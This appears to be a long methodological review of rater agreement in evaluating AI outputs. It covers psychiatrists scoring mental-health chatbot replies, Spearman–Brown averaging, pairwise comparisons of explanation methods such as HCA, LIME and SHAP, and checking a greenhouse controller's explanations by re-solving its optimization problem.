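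The 0.137-point difference between suicide and ADHD has a 95% confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.256 and a p-value of 0.022. Ten categories allow 45 pairwise comparisons, so this p-value is weak evidence unless the researchers chose the comparison in advance.

Larger distances also do not necessarily mean lower reliability, because replies about suicide may vary more in quality than replies about ADHD. An alpha for each category would help settle this, but the paper reports alphas only by factor and for all scores together.

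### Would better measurement help?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve the disagreement. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the rubric after their calibration session but differed in their values. To agree, at least one of them would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy, and longer discussion might only produce conformity. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and Jafari and colleagues likewise doubt that there is a correct answer to discover.

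A project on nearly the same subject gives reason to doubt this. VERA-MH, developed by the mental health company Spring Health, tests how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 15 clinicians with limited training rated simulated conversations, using a rubric whose options were not clearly distinct. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time. Given the shares of each rating that the paper reports, this corresponds to an alpha between about 0 and 0.15.

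The team then rewrote the rubric and trained the raters more thoroughly. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three of six clinicians rated each of 90 new conversations. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts when needed, instead of judging quality as a whole. Their answers determined one of four ratings on each of five dimensions. Pairs of clinicians now differed only 17% of the time, and alpha was 0.77.

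That alpha is pooled over the five dimensions, which probably makes it too high. The journal version of *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that about 54% of ratings for confirming a risk were "high potential for harm", compared with 1.5% for detecting one. Pooling cannot explain the fall in raw disagreement from 57% to 17%. A more serious limitation is that all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and may have shared its habits. They also received feedback after every 30 conversations, and Bentley and colleagues do not know whether agreement would stay as high without it. When two clinicians did disagree, the most common split was still between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

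#### More specific rubrics

A randomized experiment on hate speech provides the clearest evidence that instructions affect agreement. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, assigned 60 people to three groups, which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 among people who gave their personal opinion, 0.15 among those who received a short definition, and 0.78 among those who received detailed guidelines.

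A short definition was no better than none, which may matter for rubrics that describe each level in one line. But Röttger and colleagues do not claim that the guidelines changed anyone's mind. The third group applied a standard someone else had chosen. This partly supports Jafari and colleagues, because a detailed rubric can get C and A to apply the same rule about disclaimers without settling which rule is right. That is enough for researchers who only need to know whether replies meet a stated rule.

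Dividing a broad judgment into small checks can also change the result of a study. Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TN-Eval*, had therapists assess notes on therapy sessions, some written by therapists and some by language models. With 5-point scales, alpha was 0.08 for completeness, 0.16 for conciseness and 0.18 for faithfulness to the session. When the therapists instead checked individual rubric items and sentences, the values were 0.52, 0.49 and 0.62. (Part of the increase may again come from pooling, if some rubric items appear in nearly every note and others in few.)

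On the 5-point scale, the therapists rated the two language models' notes as more faithful than the human notes, with averages of 4.68 and 4.90 against 4.43. In a sentence-by-sentence check, the human notes scored higher, at 87% against 69% and 72%. The 5-point ratings apparently did not reflect invented or misinterpreted details, so the choice of rating method affected the conclusion as well as the agreement among raters.

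#### More training

Several teams have measured agreement before and after calibration. In *SciEval* (2026), two researchers coded school science lessons. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, raters scored teaching by trainee doctors. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with unstated parts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators labelled 120 episodes of AI agents at work.

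| Study | What changed | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SciEval* | Discussion of disagreements and clearer boundaries between codes | Kappa 0.23 | Kappa 0.72 |
| *Development and validity evidence* | Rater training | ICC 0.04 | ICC 0.64 |
| *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection* | Guidelines revised over four rounds | Alpha 0.02 | Alpha 0.45 in round three, 0.31 in round four |
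| *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* | One meeting about the criteria | 65% identical labels | 74% identical labels, kappa 0.31 |

The gains range from large to modest. Agreement was still low after the single meeting, which most resembles the psychiatrists' single session. Such comparisons also can't separate the effects of training, practice and easier material.

Randomized trials avoid that problem. In Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues' *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* (2023), 36 physical therapists either attended two 90-minute training sessions or studied the scoring rubric alone. Afterwards, the scores that the trained group gave students' practical exams were closer to the correct ones. *Effect of standardized training* had only four trainee raters. Kappa between trainees and experienced raters ranged across questions from 0.41 to 0.90 after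 intensive training and from 0.10 to 0.81 after minimal training. Both tasks had reference scores that raters could be trained to match, which the psychiatrists lacked.

Some mental health studies require far more rater training than a single session. In *ADAPTS* (2026), clinicians had to reach an ICC of 0.8 in training before they could rate patients' symptoms, and they recalibrated every week. Jafari and colleagues report no such minimum for their psychiatrists.

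But training can only reduce the influence of assessors' personal criteria, not eliminate it, according to *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for observing clinical skills. Higher agreement also doesn't always mean better ratings. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made language models acting as judges agree more with one another, but not with humans.

### How far three raters can take the argument

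The study had only one psychiatrist per outlook, so it can't show whether C's standard is common among culturally oriented psychiatrists or unique to C. All three trained in the United States. If the third rater had been someone who shared A's view of disclaimers, alpha for boundaries might well have been positive.

Jafari and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present their results as proof that such disagreement can occur, not as evidence of how common it is. That proof is convincing for boundaries, where a large, steady gap in the scores matches what A and C said about disclaimers. For the other factors, the study can't separate differences in outlook from inconsistency, and one 90-minute session is too little to show that better measurement wouldn't help.

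Their practical advice does not depend on that stronger claim. They recommend calculating reliability separately for each factor before averaging, and asking experts to state their outlook before they start rating. An outlook stated beforehand would serve as a prediction that the scores could contradict. For example, if C had announced that replies without a disclaimer would get a 2, researchers could have checked C's scores against the replies.

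## Studies with many raters and what averaging recovers

When the three psychiatrists scored chatbot replies for boundaries, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.087 for a single rater and 0.22 for the average of all three. Averaging helps because real differences between replies affect every rater's scores, while errors partly cancel to the extent that they are independent across raters.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

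Let Vᵢ be the variance of real quality across items and E the variance of all the errors in one rating. The reliability of one rating is then ρ = Vᵢ/(Vᵢ + E). If k raters make independent errors, the error variance of their average is E/k, so the average has a reliability of Vᵢ/(Vᵢ + E/k). Written in terms of ρ, this is the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

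For the boundaries factor, the formula gives 3 × 0.087/(1 + 2 × 0.087) = 0.261/1.174 ≈ 0.22. It also reproduces, to within 0.001, the averaged ICCs that Jafari and colleagues report for the other seven factors.

Each additional rater improves reliability less than the one before. With ρ = 0.10, going from one rater to five raises reliability from 0.10 to 0.36, while going from 20 to 24 raises it only from 0.69 to 0.73.

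When a paper reports only an averaged ICC, readers can reverse the formula to estimate the ICC for a single rater. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), experienced tutors rated replies to pupils' maths mistakes. The six-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.81 in one set of conversations and 0.77 in another, which the paper describes as good. The corresponding single-rater values are about 0.42 and 0.36.

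### The greenhouse panel's averages

The table applies the formula to the alphas that Naagarajan and colleagues published for their seven specialists.

| Score | Alpha | Estimated reliability of the average of seven | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.12 | 0.49 | 30 |
| Trust | 0.14 | 0.53 | 25 |
| Clarity | 0.26 | 0.71 | 12 |

Reliability is also the expected correlation between the averages of two independent panels of the same size. If seven other specialists had scored the same explanations for accuracy, their averages would have correlated with the first panel's at about 0.49. That is far higher than the alpha of 0.12, but still too low to rank individual explanations with much confidence.

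These estimates are rough because they come from so few explanations. If the true ICC is anywhere from −0.04 to 0.42, as in the earlier example with ten explanations, the reliability of the average could be anywhere from zero to 0.84.

Differences in leniency, on the other hand, make the estimates too low. In the first row of the variance model's table, alpha was 0.11, which the formula turns into about 0.47. But leniency cancels if all seven raters score every explanation, and without it the reliability of the order of the averages is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5/7) ≈ 0.74. (The formula breaks down altogether on the psychiatrists' alpha of −0.203 for boundaries. It gives −1.03, which makes no sense as a reliability.)

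Leniency does affect the panel's average score. If it varies between specialists with a variance of 0.5, it alone gives the average of seven specialists a standard error of √(0.5/7) ≈ 0.27 points, however many explanations they score. Seven other specialists could easily have given an average accuracy score of 3.0 or 3.6 instead of 3.29.

### Two opposed camps

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that errors are random and raters are interchangeable. Suppose 30 engineers score a detailed, a medium and a brief explanation 5, 3 and 1 for usefulness, while ten psychologists score them 1, 3 and 5. The averages are 4, 3 and 2. The single-rater ICC is 0.31 and the averaged ICC is 0.95, but the averages reverse the ranking given by the psychologists, who are a quarter of the raters. With ten engineers and 30 psychologists, the averages would reverse and the averaged ICC would again be 0.95. The high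 value means only that another panel with the same mix would produce similar averages.

Jafari and colleagues object to averaging for a related reason. The psychiatrists' combined average for boundaries, 3.16, lies between the standards of A and C and reflects neither. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the scores to train a chatbot or decide whether a reply is acceptable. It matters less for comparing chatbots, because all three psychiatrists scored every reply.

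### Twenty-four raters for each explanation

Few studies of explanations have close to the 30 raters in the table. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues recruited 167 lay people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations. The explanations concerned mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. One might state, for example, that the model would have classified a mushroom as edible if the mushroom had not smelled fishy.

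Each participant rated 12 explanations on a four-point scale. They judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. This produced 2,004 sets of five ratings, or about 24 sets per explanation.

Liedeker and colleagues calculated single-rater and averaged ICCs but report no values for either. They describe the reliability of the averages only as "higher but still modest". With 24 raters, a single-rater ICC of 0.10 would give an averaged ICC of 0.73. If "modest" means 0.5 to 0.7, the single-rater ICC was about 0.04 to 0.09.

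Restricted range probably contributed, since all the explanations came from one method and Liedeker and colleagues used only those that changed the model's output. The averages for the 85 explanations had a standard deviation of just 0.22 points. Differences in leniency also did not fully cancel in the averages, because different participants rated different batches.

#### Can automated metrics predict the ratings?

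The study mainly set out to test seven metrics that software can calculate without human raters. They include the number of features an explanation changes, the size of the changes and whether those features are important to the model's predictions. Across all 85 explanations, six of the metrics had almost no correlation with the combined rating (between -0.1 and 0.1). The seventh, which measures how much closer the altered case is to its new class than to any other, had a correlation of 0.31.

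Unreliable ratings weaken such correlations, but not by this much. If the averages had a reliability of 0.5, a metric that perfectly captured the real differences among them would still correlate with them at √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

Pooling the three datasets hid some stronger relationships. For mushrooms, participants preferred explanations with fewer and smaller changes, and several metrics had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, they preferred more comprehensive explanations, and some correlations were between 0.37 and 0.52. For heart disease, no metric had a significant correlation. The study tested 126 correlations within the datasets, so about six would have been significant by chance.

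Combining metrics did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five types of predictive model and tested each model on explanations not used to fit it. On average, every type did worse than predicting the mean rating for every explanation. The best result they highlight explained 33% of the variance in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. Some of that was probably luck, since it was the best of 127 combinations on only 25 explanations.

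Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge that with 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, their study could reliably detect only large effects. The metrics and lay people's ratings could still be moderately related, but the results do not support using the metrics in place of the ratings. They also do not show whether the metrics or the ratings better reflect an explanation's real quality.

### Many ratings but few raters per item

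A large total number of ratings does little to make individual items' scores more reliable if each item has only a few raters. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), Jurenka and colleagues at Google asked teaching experts to judge single messages from two AI tutors. For each of nine behaviours, such as explaining a concept or pointing out a mistake, the experts decided whether the tutor should have shown it at that point and whether it did, rather than using a 1-to-5 scale.

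The experts made 66,604 judgments about LearnLM-Tutor, with an alpha of 0.36, and 73,262 about Gemini 1.0, with an alpha of 0.33. But the median message had only three raters. At an alpha of 0.36, averaging three raters' scores gives a reliability of about 0.63. Jurenka and colleagues used majority votes instead of averages, which should improve reliability by a roughly similar amount.

Agreement varied widely between behaviours. For LearnLM-Tutor, alpha was 0.66 both for explaining concepts and for keeping the student active, but only 0.03 for identifying the student's goal and 0.02 for monitoring motivation. With an alpha of 0.03, averaged ratings would need about 130 raters per message to reach a reliability of 0.80. Raters can see an explanation in the text but must infer whether a tutor is monitoring the student's motivation.

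Jurenka and colleagues point out that their overall alphas resemble earlier ones, such as 0.37 for judging whether an AI's reply broke a general rule against harm. *SPHERE* (2025), which proposes a standard way to describe evaluations of human-AI systems, classifies the reliability of the same tutoring result as low. Both descriptions are fair. The comparison between the tutors is more dependable than the rating of any one message because it averages over more than 500 messages from each tutor, but averaging would not remove a bias that the experts share.

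### Modelling the raters

Google's follow-up study, *LearnLM* (2024), used 10,192 expert assessments. Its regressions include an effect for each expert and each scenario, so they do not treat repeated ratings by one person as independent.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, used the same idea to study explanations. They tested whether a text by GPT-5.6 Sol helps people with the charts that XAI methods produce. They showed 128 people seven charts with and without the text. For each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction. The analysis treats each rating as a sum:

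rating = baseline + effect of the text + scenario + order + participant's own level + error

The participant's own level, which statisticians call a random intercept, captures leniency, which had a large effect here. Cronbach's alpha across the seven scenarios was 0.81 for understanding and 0.84 for trust. Inverting the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of about 0.4 between one person's scores for any two scenarios.

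The text raised understanding by 0.35 points (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43) and trust by 0.26 (0.18 to 0.33). These estimates come from a model that assumes the text helps everyone equally. Truss and colleagues then added a random slope, which lets the effect differ between people. The averages stayed the same, but the intervals widened by about 60%, to 0.22 to 0.48 for understanding and 0.14 to 0.37 for trust.

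The text's effect on ratings of understanding averaged 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.49 between people. If the effects follow a bell curve, the text lowers the ratings of about a quarter of people. In the raw data, 26% of participants gave lower average ratings for understanding with the text, and 56% gave higher ones. A random intercept alone would have missed this variation, so researchers who suspect that raters respond in opposite directions need a random slope as well.

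The study also includes a comparison in which leniency cannot cancel, because different people rated each version. Half the participants saw all the charts with the text first, and half saw them without it first. When Truss and colleagues used only these first ratings, the standard error for trust tripled from 0.036 to 0.112, and the estimated effect fell from 0.26 to 0.10, which was not significant. They attribute the loss of significance to lower precision rather than a change in the estimate. But an effect of 0.26 would still have been significant with the larger standard error, so the smaller estimate matters too. Participants may have given higher trust ratings partly because they could compare the two versions.

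#### Correcting for strict raters

Item-response models, which come from educational testing, go further and estimate what an item's score would have been without its raters' habits. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one to summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four criteria from 1 to 7. With Pₖ as the probability of a score of k, the model is

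log(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k

Each extra unit of a rater's severity divides the odds of their giving the higher of two neighbouring scores by about 2.7. Each rater also has their own thresholds between scores, which show whether they avoid the ends of the scale. Raters' assignments must overlap, because if one group scores summaries that nobody else scores, the model cannot distinguish harsh raters from bad summaries.

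In the raw averages, T5 ranked above all the other language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback moved above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores can lead developers to choose the wrong system.

The change in ranking needs more support. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they received, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's raw average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a combined version, and separate fits may not share a zero point. They present the work as a proof of concept.

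A severity correction can make raters comparable, but it also treats strictness as an error and cannot identify which raters have the right standard. In the study of loan and diabetes explanations, experts were rightly stricter than lay people about charts that the language model had misread. The correction would have moved the experts' scores towards the lay raters' scores.

### One overall impression

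Neither averaging nor a severity correction can separate qualities that raters do not distinguish. In the counterfactual study, one component accounted for 74% of the variance in answers to the five questions. That figure and the Cronbach's alpha of 0.88 both imply that answers to any two questions correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.7. Liedeker and colleagues take this as evidence of a single notion of perceived quality and average the five answers into one score.

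Participants may instead have formed one overall impression and based every answer on it. The accuracy question strengthens this suspicion because it was about whether the model's prediction was right, and a correct prediction can come with a confusing explanation.

Some of the correlation between the five questions may come from the participants rather than the explanations. A generous participant who answers all five favourably, whatever the explanation, makes the answers correlate. The low single-rater ICC means that differences between explanations accounted for little of the variance in individual ratings. If Liedeker and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha from individual ratings, most of the variance the five questions shared must have come from participants' habits and personal reactions.

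Experts show the same pattern. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on a general sense of risk. They may have, but a harmless reply deserves top scores on both factors, so some correlation is expected even if raters judge each factor separately.

It also complicates Truss and colleagues' result for trust. In their analysis, better understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point gain in trust. But each participant answered the understanding and trust questions about the same chart, one after the other. If the text only improved their general impression, both ratings would rise together and the analysis would give much the same result. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they measured understanding without manipulating it, so they cannot show that it caused the gain in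 trust.

For the greenhouse panel, this weakens any separate claims about clarity, accuracy and trust. The three averages are within 0.22 points of each other, and Naagarajan and colleagues do not report how strongly the scores correlated. If the correlations were about 0.65, the three scores would carry only as much information as 1.3 independent scores. A specialist who liked the clear prose might have scored accuracy higher without checking the cause.

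Researchers can partly test for this with existing ratings by averaging the accuracy scores from half the raters and the clarity scores from the other half, then correlating the two sets of averages across explanations. Personal habits and impressions can't produce a correlation between different people's scores. If a strong correlation remains, either the clearer explanations are more accurate or fluent writing has misled both halves in the same way.

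## Comparing explanations instead of scoring them

Two experts can disagree about how good an explanation is and still agree that it is better than another. Naagarajan and colleagues defend their low alphas this way. They conclude that their specialists agree on relative quality, even though the scores differ, because the specialists mostly preferred HCA's explanations to those of two standard methods.

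### What comparing removes

In a pairwise comparison, a rater picks the better of two explanations instead of scoring each. In the variance model, the difference between one rater's scores for explanations A and B is

(quality of A − quality of B) + (noise for A − noise for B)

Asking raters to choose between two explanations cancels out differences in leniency, as does having every rater score both methods. A strict engineer who would give A a 3 and B a 2 makes the same choice as a generous one who would give them a 5 and a 4, and neither has to decide what each score means.

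The other causes of disagreement remain. If two explanations are about equally good, raters choose between them almost at random, so restricted range lowers agreement here too. Engineers who want detail and psychologists who want brevity will still pick opposite explanations. Comparing may also add new problems. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, warns that comparisons can amplify unimportant differences, such as tone, and can produce contradictory rankings.

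### HCA against LIME and SHAP

LIME alters a system's inputs to find which changes affect the output most, whereas SHAP estimates each input's contribution. For a predictive controller, both usually attribute an action to current conditions. For one heating decision, LIME's explanation included only the low indoor and outdoor temperatures, while HCA's also included the cold forecast.

The specialists answered three questions about such pairs.

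| Question | Chose HCA over LIME | Chose HCA over SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Causal depth: which better identifies the root cause? | 68% | 71% |
| Temporal reasoning: which better accounts for the timing? | 65% | 69% |
| Actionability: which would better support your decisions in a control room? | 62% | 67% |

Naagarajan and colleagues report that these majorities are statistically significant (p < 0.05) and that HCA ranked higher in every group of evaluators. They do not give the number of comparisons, the results for each group or any measure of agreement on the choices.

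### What a 68% majority can mean

Suppose each specialist independently picks HCA over LIME with probability 0.68 on every item. The probability that two specialists both pick HCA or both pick LIME is then 0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 0.565. This is also the agreement expected by chance when 68% of all choices go to HCA, so alpha is about 0. If all the specialists instead pick HCA on the same 68% of items and LIME on the rest, they always agree and alpha is 1.

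Alpha can even be negative when one method wins most of the choices. If five of the seven specialists always pick HCA and two always pick LIME, HCA wins 71% of the choices, but only 11 of the 21 pairs of specialists agree on each item, which is less agreement than expected by chance.

| Pattern of choices | Share for HCA | Pairs that agree | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks HCA 68% of the time, independently | 68% | 56.5% | 0 |
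| Everyone picks HCA on the same 68% of items | 68% | 100% | 1 |
| Five always pick HCA, two always pick LIME | 71% | 52% | −0.17 |

The majorities therefore do not show that the specialists agreed. To measure agreement, Naagarajan and colleagues would have to calculate alpha from the choices themselves, which is straightforward. *PsyAgent* (2026) reports a nominal alpha for three raters' choices on 90 pairs, separately from the intraclass correlations for their Likert ratings.

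The preference for HCA could still be real if alpha were near 0. If every specialist independently picked HCA 95% of the time, two of them would agree in 90.5% of cases, but alpha would be 0. They would all think HCA was usually better but would not agree on which cases were the exceptions.

### Many choices by seven people

A binomial test calculates how likely a majority would be if every choice were an independent coin toss. One person's choices are unlikely to be independent, since a specialist who values forecasts will tend to keep picking HCA.

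Suppose each of the seven specialists made 22 choices on one question, and any two choices by the same person had a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the 154 choices by 1 + 21 × 0.1 = 3.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 50 independent ones. A 68% majority would still be significant (p ≈ 0.01), but a 62% majority would not (p ≈ 0.09). In the extreme case, where each specialist picks the same method all 22 times, there are only seven independent choices, and a split of five to two or wider would occur by chance 45% of the time.

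In *XSPLAIN* (2026), 51 people picked the best of three explanation methods. The study avoids this problem by testing each item separately, so each person contributes one choice to each test. With only seven specialists, reporting each one's percentage would be more useful. If all seven picked HCA more than half the time, that would be good evidence of a shared preference, because seven coin tosses all land the same way only 1.6% of the time.

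### Questions that suit HCA

HCA was built to find root causes and explain actions that depend on forecasts, and two of the three questions ask about these tasks. The question about timing used a pre-emptive action based on a forecast as its example. Naagarajan and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP cannot explain such actions, so HCA's win on this question was predictable. The specialists did not choose HCA in 35% of the comparisons with LIME, which is more surprising. HCA's account of the forecast may sometimes have been wrong or hard to follow, or many of the choices may have been close to random.

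Actionability is the fairest of the three criteria because an explanation does not need to mention a forecast to be useful. HCA's majorities were smallest on that criterion.

The results also depend on which methods HCA is compared with. In the automated scoring of greenhouse explanations, two methods that analyse the controller's trajectories scored closer to HCA than LIME and SHAP did, but the reported expert comparisons include neither of these two methods.

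### Low agreement on rankings

Asking for a ranking does not guarantee agreement. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), three annotators ranked three explanations of the verdict on each of 40 claims. One was the fact-checkers' own summary, and two models produced the others by selecting sentences from the fact-checkers' longer report. Alpha was 0.26 for coverage of the important points, 0.18 for avoiding redundancy, −0.1 for avoiding contradictions and 0.32 for overall quality.

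These values are about as low as the greenhouse panel's alphas for Likert scores. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that small shifts in rank and a tendency to declare ties reduced agreement, and that the task may be too hard for people. With three ranks, a shift of one place is half the scale.

Allowing ties can also let differences in leniency back into the rankings. On contradictions, one annotator gave the three kinds of explanation average ranks of 1.03, 1.13 and 1.18, so nearly all of them tied for first place. Another annotator's averages were 2.18, 1.63 and 1.92. A ranking without ties would have prevented the first annotator from being more generous in this way.

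Even so, the annotators agreed more about the methods than about individual explanations. On coverage, all three gave the fact-checkers' summaries the best average rank and placed the two models in the same order. Naagarajan and colleagues claim this kind of agreement for HCA. Atanasova and colleagues could show it because they reported each annotator's averages. On overall quality, all three annotators ranked the fact-checkers' summaries first but split two to one over which model was better.

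### Scores and comparisons from the same raters

The best test of the defence is to have the same people score and compare the same items. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with 150 Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, scored the paintings on five qualities, from 1 to 5. After two days' rest, they compared the same paintings in pairs.

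The researchers then converted the scores into choices, with the higher-scored painting winning and equal scores counting as a tie. On the same pairs, alpha was 0.37 for the experts' direct comparisons and 0.31 for the choices derived from their scores. All five experts agreed on 42% of the direct comparisons and 29% of the derived choices.

Leniency cannot explain this gap, because converting scores into choices already removes its effect. The five-point scale may explain part of it, since two paintings with the same score count as tied even if the expert could tell them apart. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

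Comparing took 108 expert-hours, while scoring took 7. Two experts' rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 when they came from comparisons and 0.62 when they came from scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two experts' scores would have a reliability of about 0.77, and scoring by two experts took about an eighth of the time that one expert spent comparing. If the aim is a reliable ranking, adding raters may take less expert time than switching to comparisons.

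In a study of machine translation, comparison alone made even less difference. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. The table shows alpha for the translators' agreement on which of two translations was better, or whether the two tied.

| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
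|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Pick the better of two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Song and colleagues suggest that translators choosing the better translation must weigh accuracy, style and other qualities at once, and that marking errors makes the decision clearer. They had deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which probably kept all the agreement values low. For a controller, the equivalent would be to show engineers two explanations together and have them mark every wrong or missing cause in each.

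*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses two measures of agreement that are not comparable, although its results seem to offer stronger support for the defence. Alpha for evaluators' scores was often close to zero, while there was more overlap between the ideas that each evaluator scored above their own median. The study calculates overlap by dividing the number of ideas that both evaluators scored above their medians by the number that at least one of them did. Two random selections of half the ideas would have an overlap of about a third, so only values clearly above that are evidence of agreement.

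### Preferences that depend on the rater

Raters can still value different things when they compare outputs instead of scoring them. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts rank research reports written by AI systems, three at a time. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55% of pairs. (The paper reports 82.9% agreement with half credit when only one expert declared a tie, but even half credit for every remaining pair would bring the figure to only 77.5%.) One expert's preferences mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

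Agreement also depended on how much the systems differed in quality. It was 73% when raters compared a strong system with the weakest one, but 55% when they compared the two best. HCA's percentages would likewise be hard to interpret without knowing how much its explanations differed in quality from LIME's and SHAP's.

Groups of raters can prefer different explanations even when one method wins overall. In a survey described in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, 148 people picked the best explanations of how a model recognized animals in pictures. The ProtoPNet method won overall with 1,045 points, against 763 for ACE, but respondents with no experience of XAI methods preferred ACE. Respondents' choices were also related to which features they had expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. They may have rewarded explanations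 that matched their own reasoning rather than the model's.

Clinicians were also divided over which explanations they preferred. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, showed 32 clinicians four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. Fifteen ranked GPT-4's written reasons first, and 12 preferred LIME. GPT-4 wrote those reasons from the patient's admission notes and the predicted outcome, not from the model's inner workings. An explanation can therefore be the most popular without describing how the model reached its prediction.

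Winning a comparison also doesn't mean that an explanation is good enough to use, since HCA could beat LIME in a scenario where both name the wrong cause. One remedy is to combine comparisons with absolute judgments. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) did this for search results, using a language model as the judge. The model's comparisons ranked the documents found for each query but could not show whether one query's results were better than another's. The researchers therefore added five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answered the query. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.54 to 0.80. Engineers comparing two explanations of a heating decision could similarly say whether each one names the right cause.

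## Checking explanations against known answers and task performance

The seven specialists scored HCA's explanations for accuracy from 1 to 5, although the reason for a controller's action is a matter of fact. Anyone with access to the optimization problem behind the action can change the problem, solve it again and see whether the action changes.

### Removing a limit and solving again

Naagarajan and colleagues describe such a test, in which HCA removes a limit and solves the problem again. The limit was a cause if the controller then chooses a different action and the predicted climate, which had stayed within the limit, now breaks it.

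Both conditions matter. Suppose that without a lower temperature limit the controller would still heat at 70% now, but would switch the heating off two hours later and let the greenhouse get too cold. The limit then explains the later heating but not the current heating. HCA's greenhouse procedure checks only whether the predicted climate breaks the limit, so it could name the wrong cause for the current heating.

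For the heating decision at 07:45, the controller's model predicted 20.2 °C at 10:30 with the heating at 70% and 17.5 °C without it, so the heating kept the greenhouse above 18 °C, the bottom of its comfort range. This comparison doesn't show why the controller heated, because it removes the heating but leaves the 18 °C limit in place. The controller is also rewarded for crop growth and penalized when humidity leaves its preferred range. If it had heated for one of those reasons, the model would still have predicted 17.5 °C without heating. A complete check would also need to remove the limit and test whether the controller still heats.

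Removing the penalty for temperatures below 18 °C and solving again would test the explanation. If the heating fell from 70% to zero, the comfort limit was the reason for it. If it fell to 40%, the limit was part of the reason, and if it stayed at 70%, the explanation was wrong. Naagarajan and colleagues do not report the heating level without the penalty.

The explanation makes several claims, and a researcher can check each one separately.

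| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast was for 5 °C outside and no sun | Look up the forecast | Correct |
| Without heating, the greenhouse would reach 17.5 °C by 10:30 | Run the model with the heating off | Correct |
| 18 °C is a hard safety limit | Read the controller's specification | Wrong: the hard limit is 14 °C |
| The 18 °C limit caused the heating | Remove the limit and solve again | Not reported |
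| The cold forecast caused the heating | Solve again with a mild forecast | Not reported |

### What is left for experts to judge

Elangovan and colleagues (2024) recommend splitting a text into single facts and checking each one, because fluent writing can distort Likert ratings of factual correctness. An accuracy rating of 3 might mean that a rater noticed a wrong safety limit or found the text hard to follow, whereas checking each fact shows which claim is wrong. They acknowledge that this method does not work for qualities such as coherence, which belong to the text as a whole.

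Re-solving is also fast. HCA's counterfactual calculations take roughly 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per explanation, so testing all six comfort limits (upper and lower for temperature, humidity and CO₂) should take about a second. There is little reason to have raters decide what caused the heating when a computer can test it this quickly.

Experts still have to decide which causes to test and recognize when two of them overlap. If the greenhouse needed heating both to stay warm and to keep the air dry, removing either limit alone might leave the action unchanged, and the test would find no cause. An engineer who suspected this could remove both limits at once. Engineers also have to decide how large a change in the action counts as an effect, since the solver may return a slightly different solution for numerical reasons.

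Re-solving also assumes that the controller's model of the greenhouse is accurate. If the model overestimates how quickly the greenhouse loses heat, the explanation can be correct even though the heating wastes energy. A grower might notice the waste, but solving the same model again would not reveal it.

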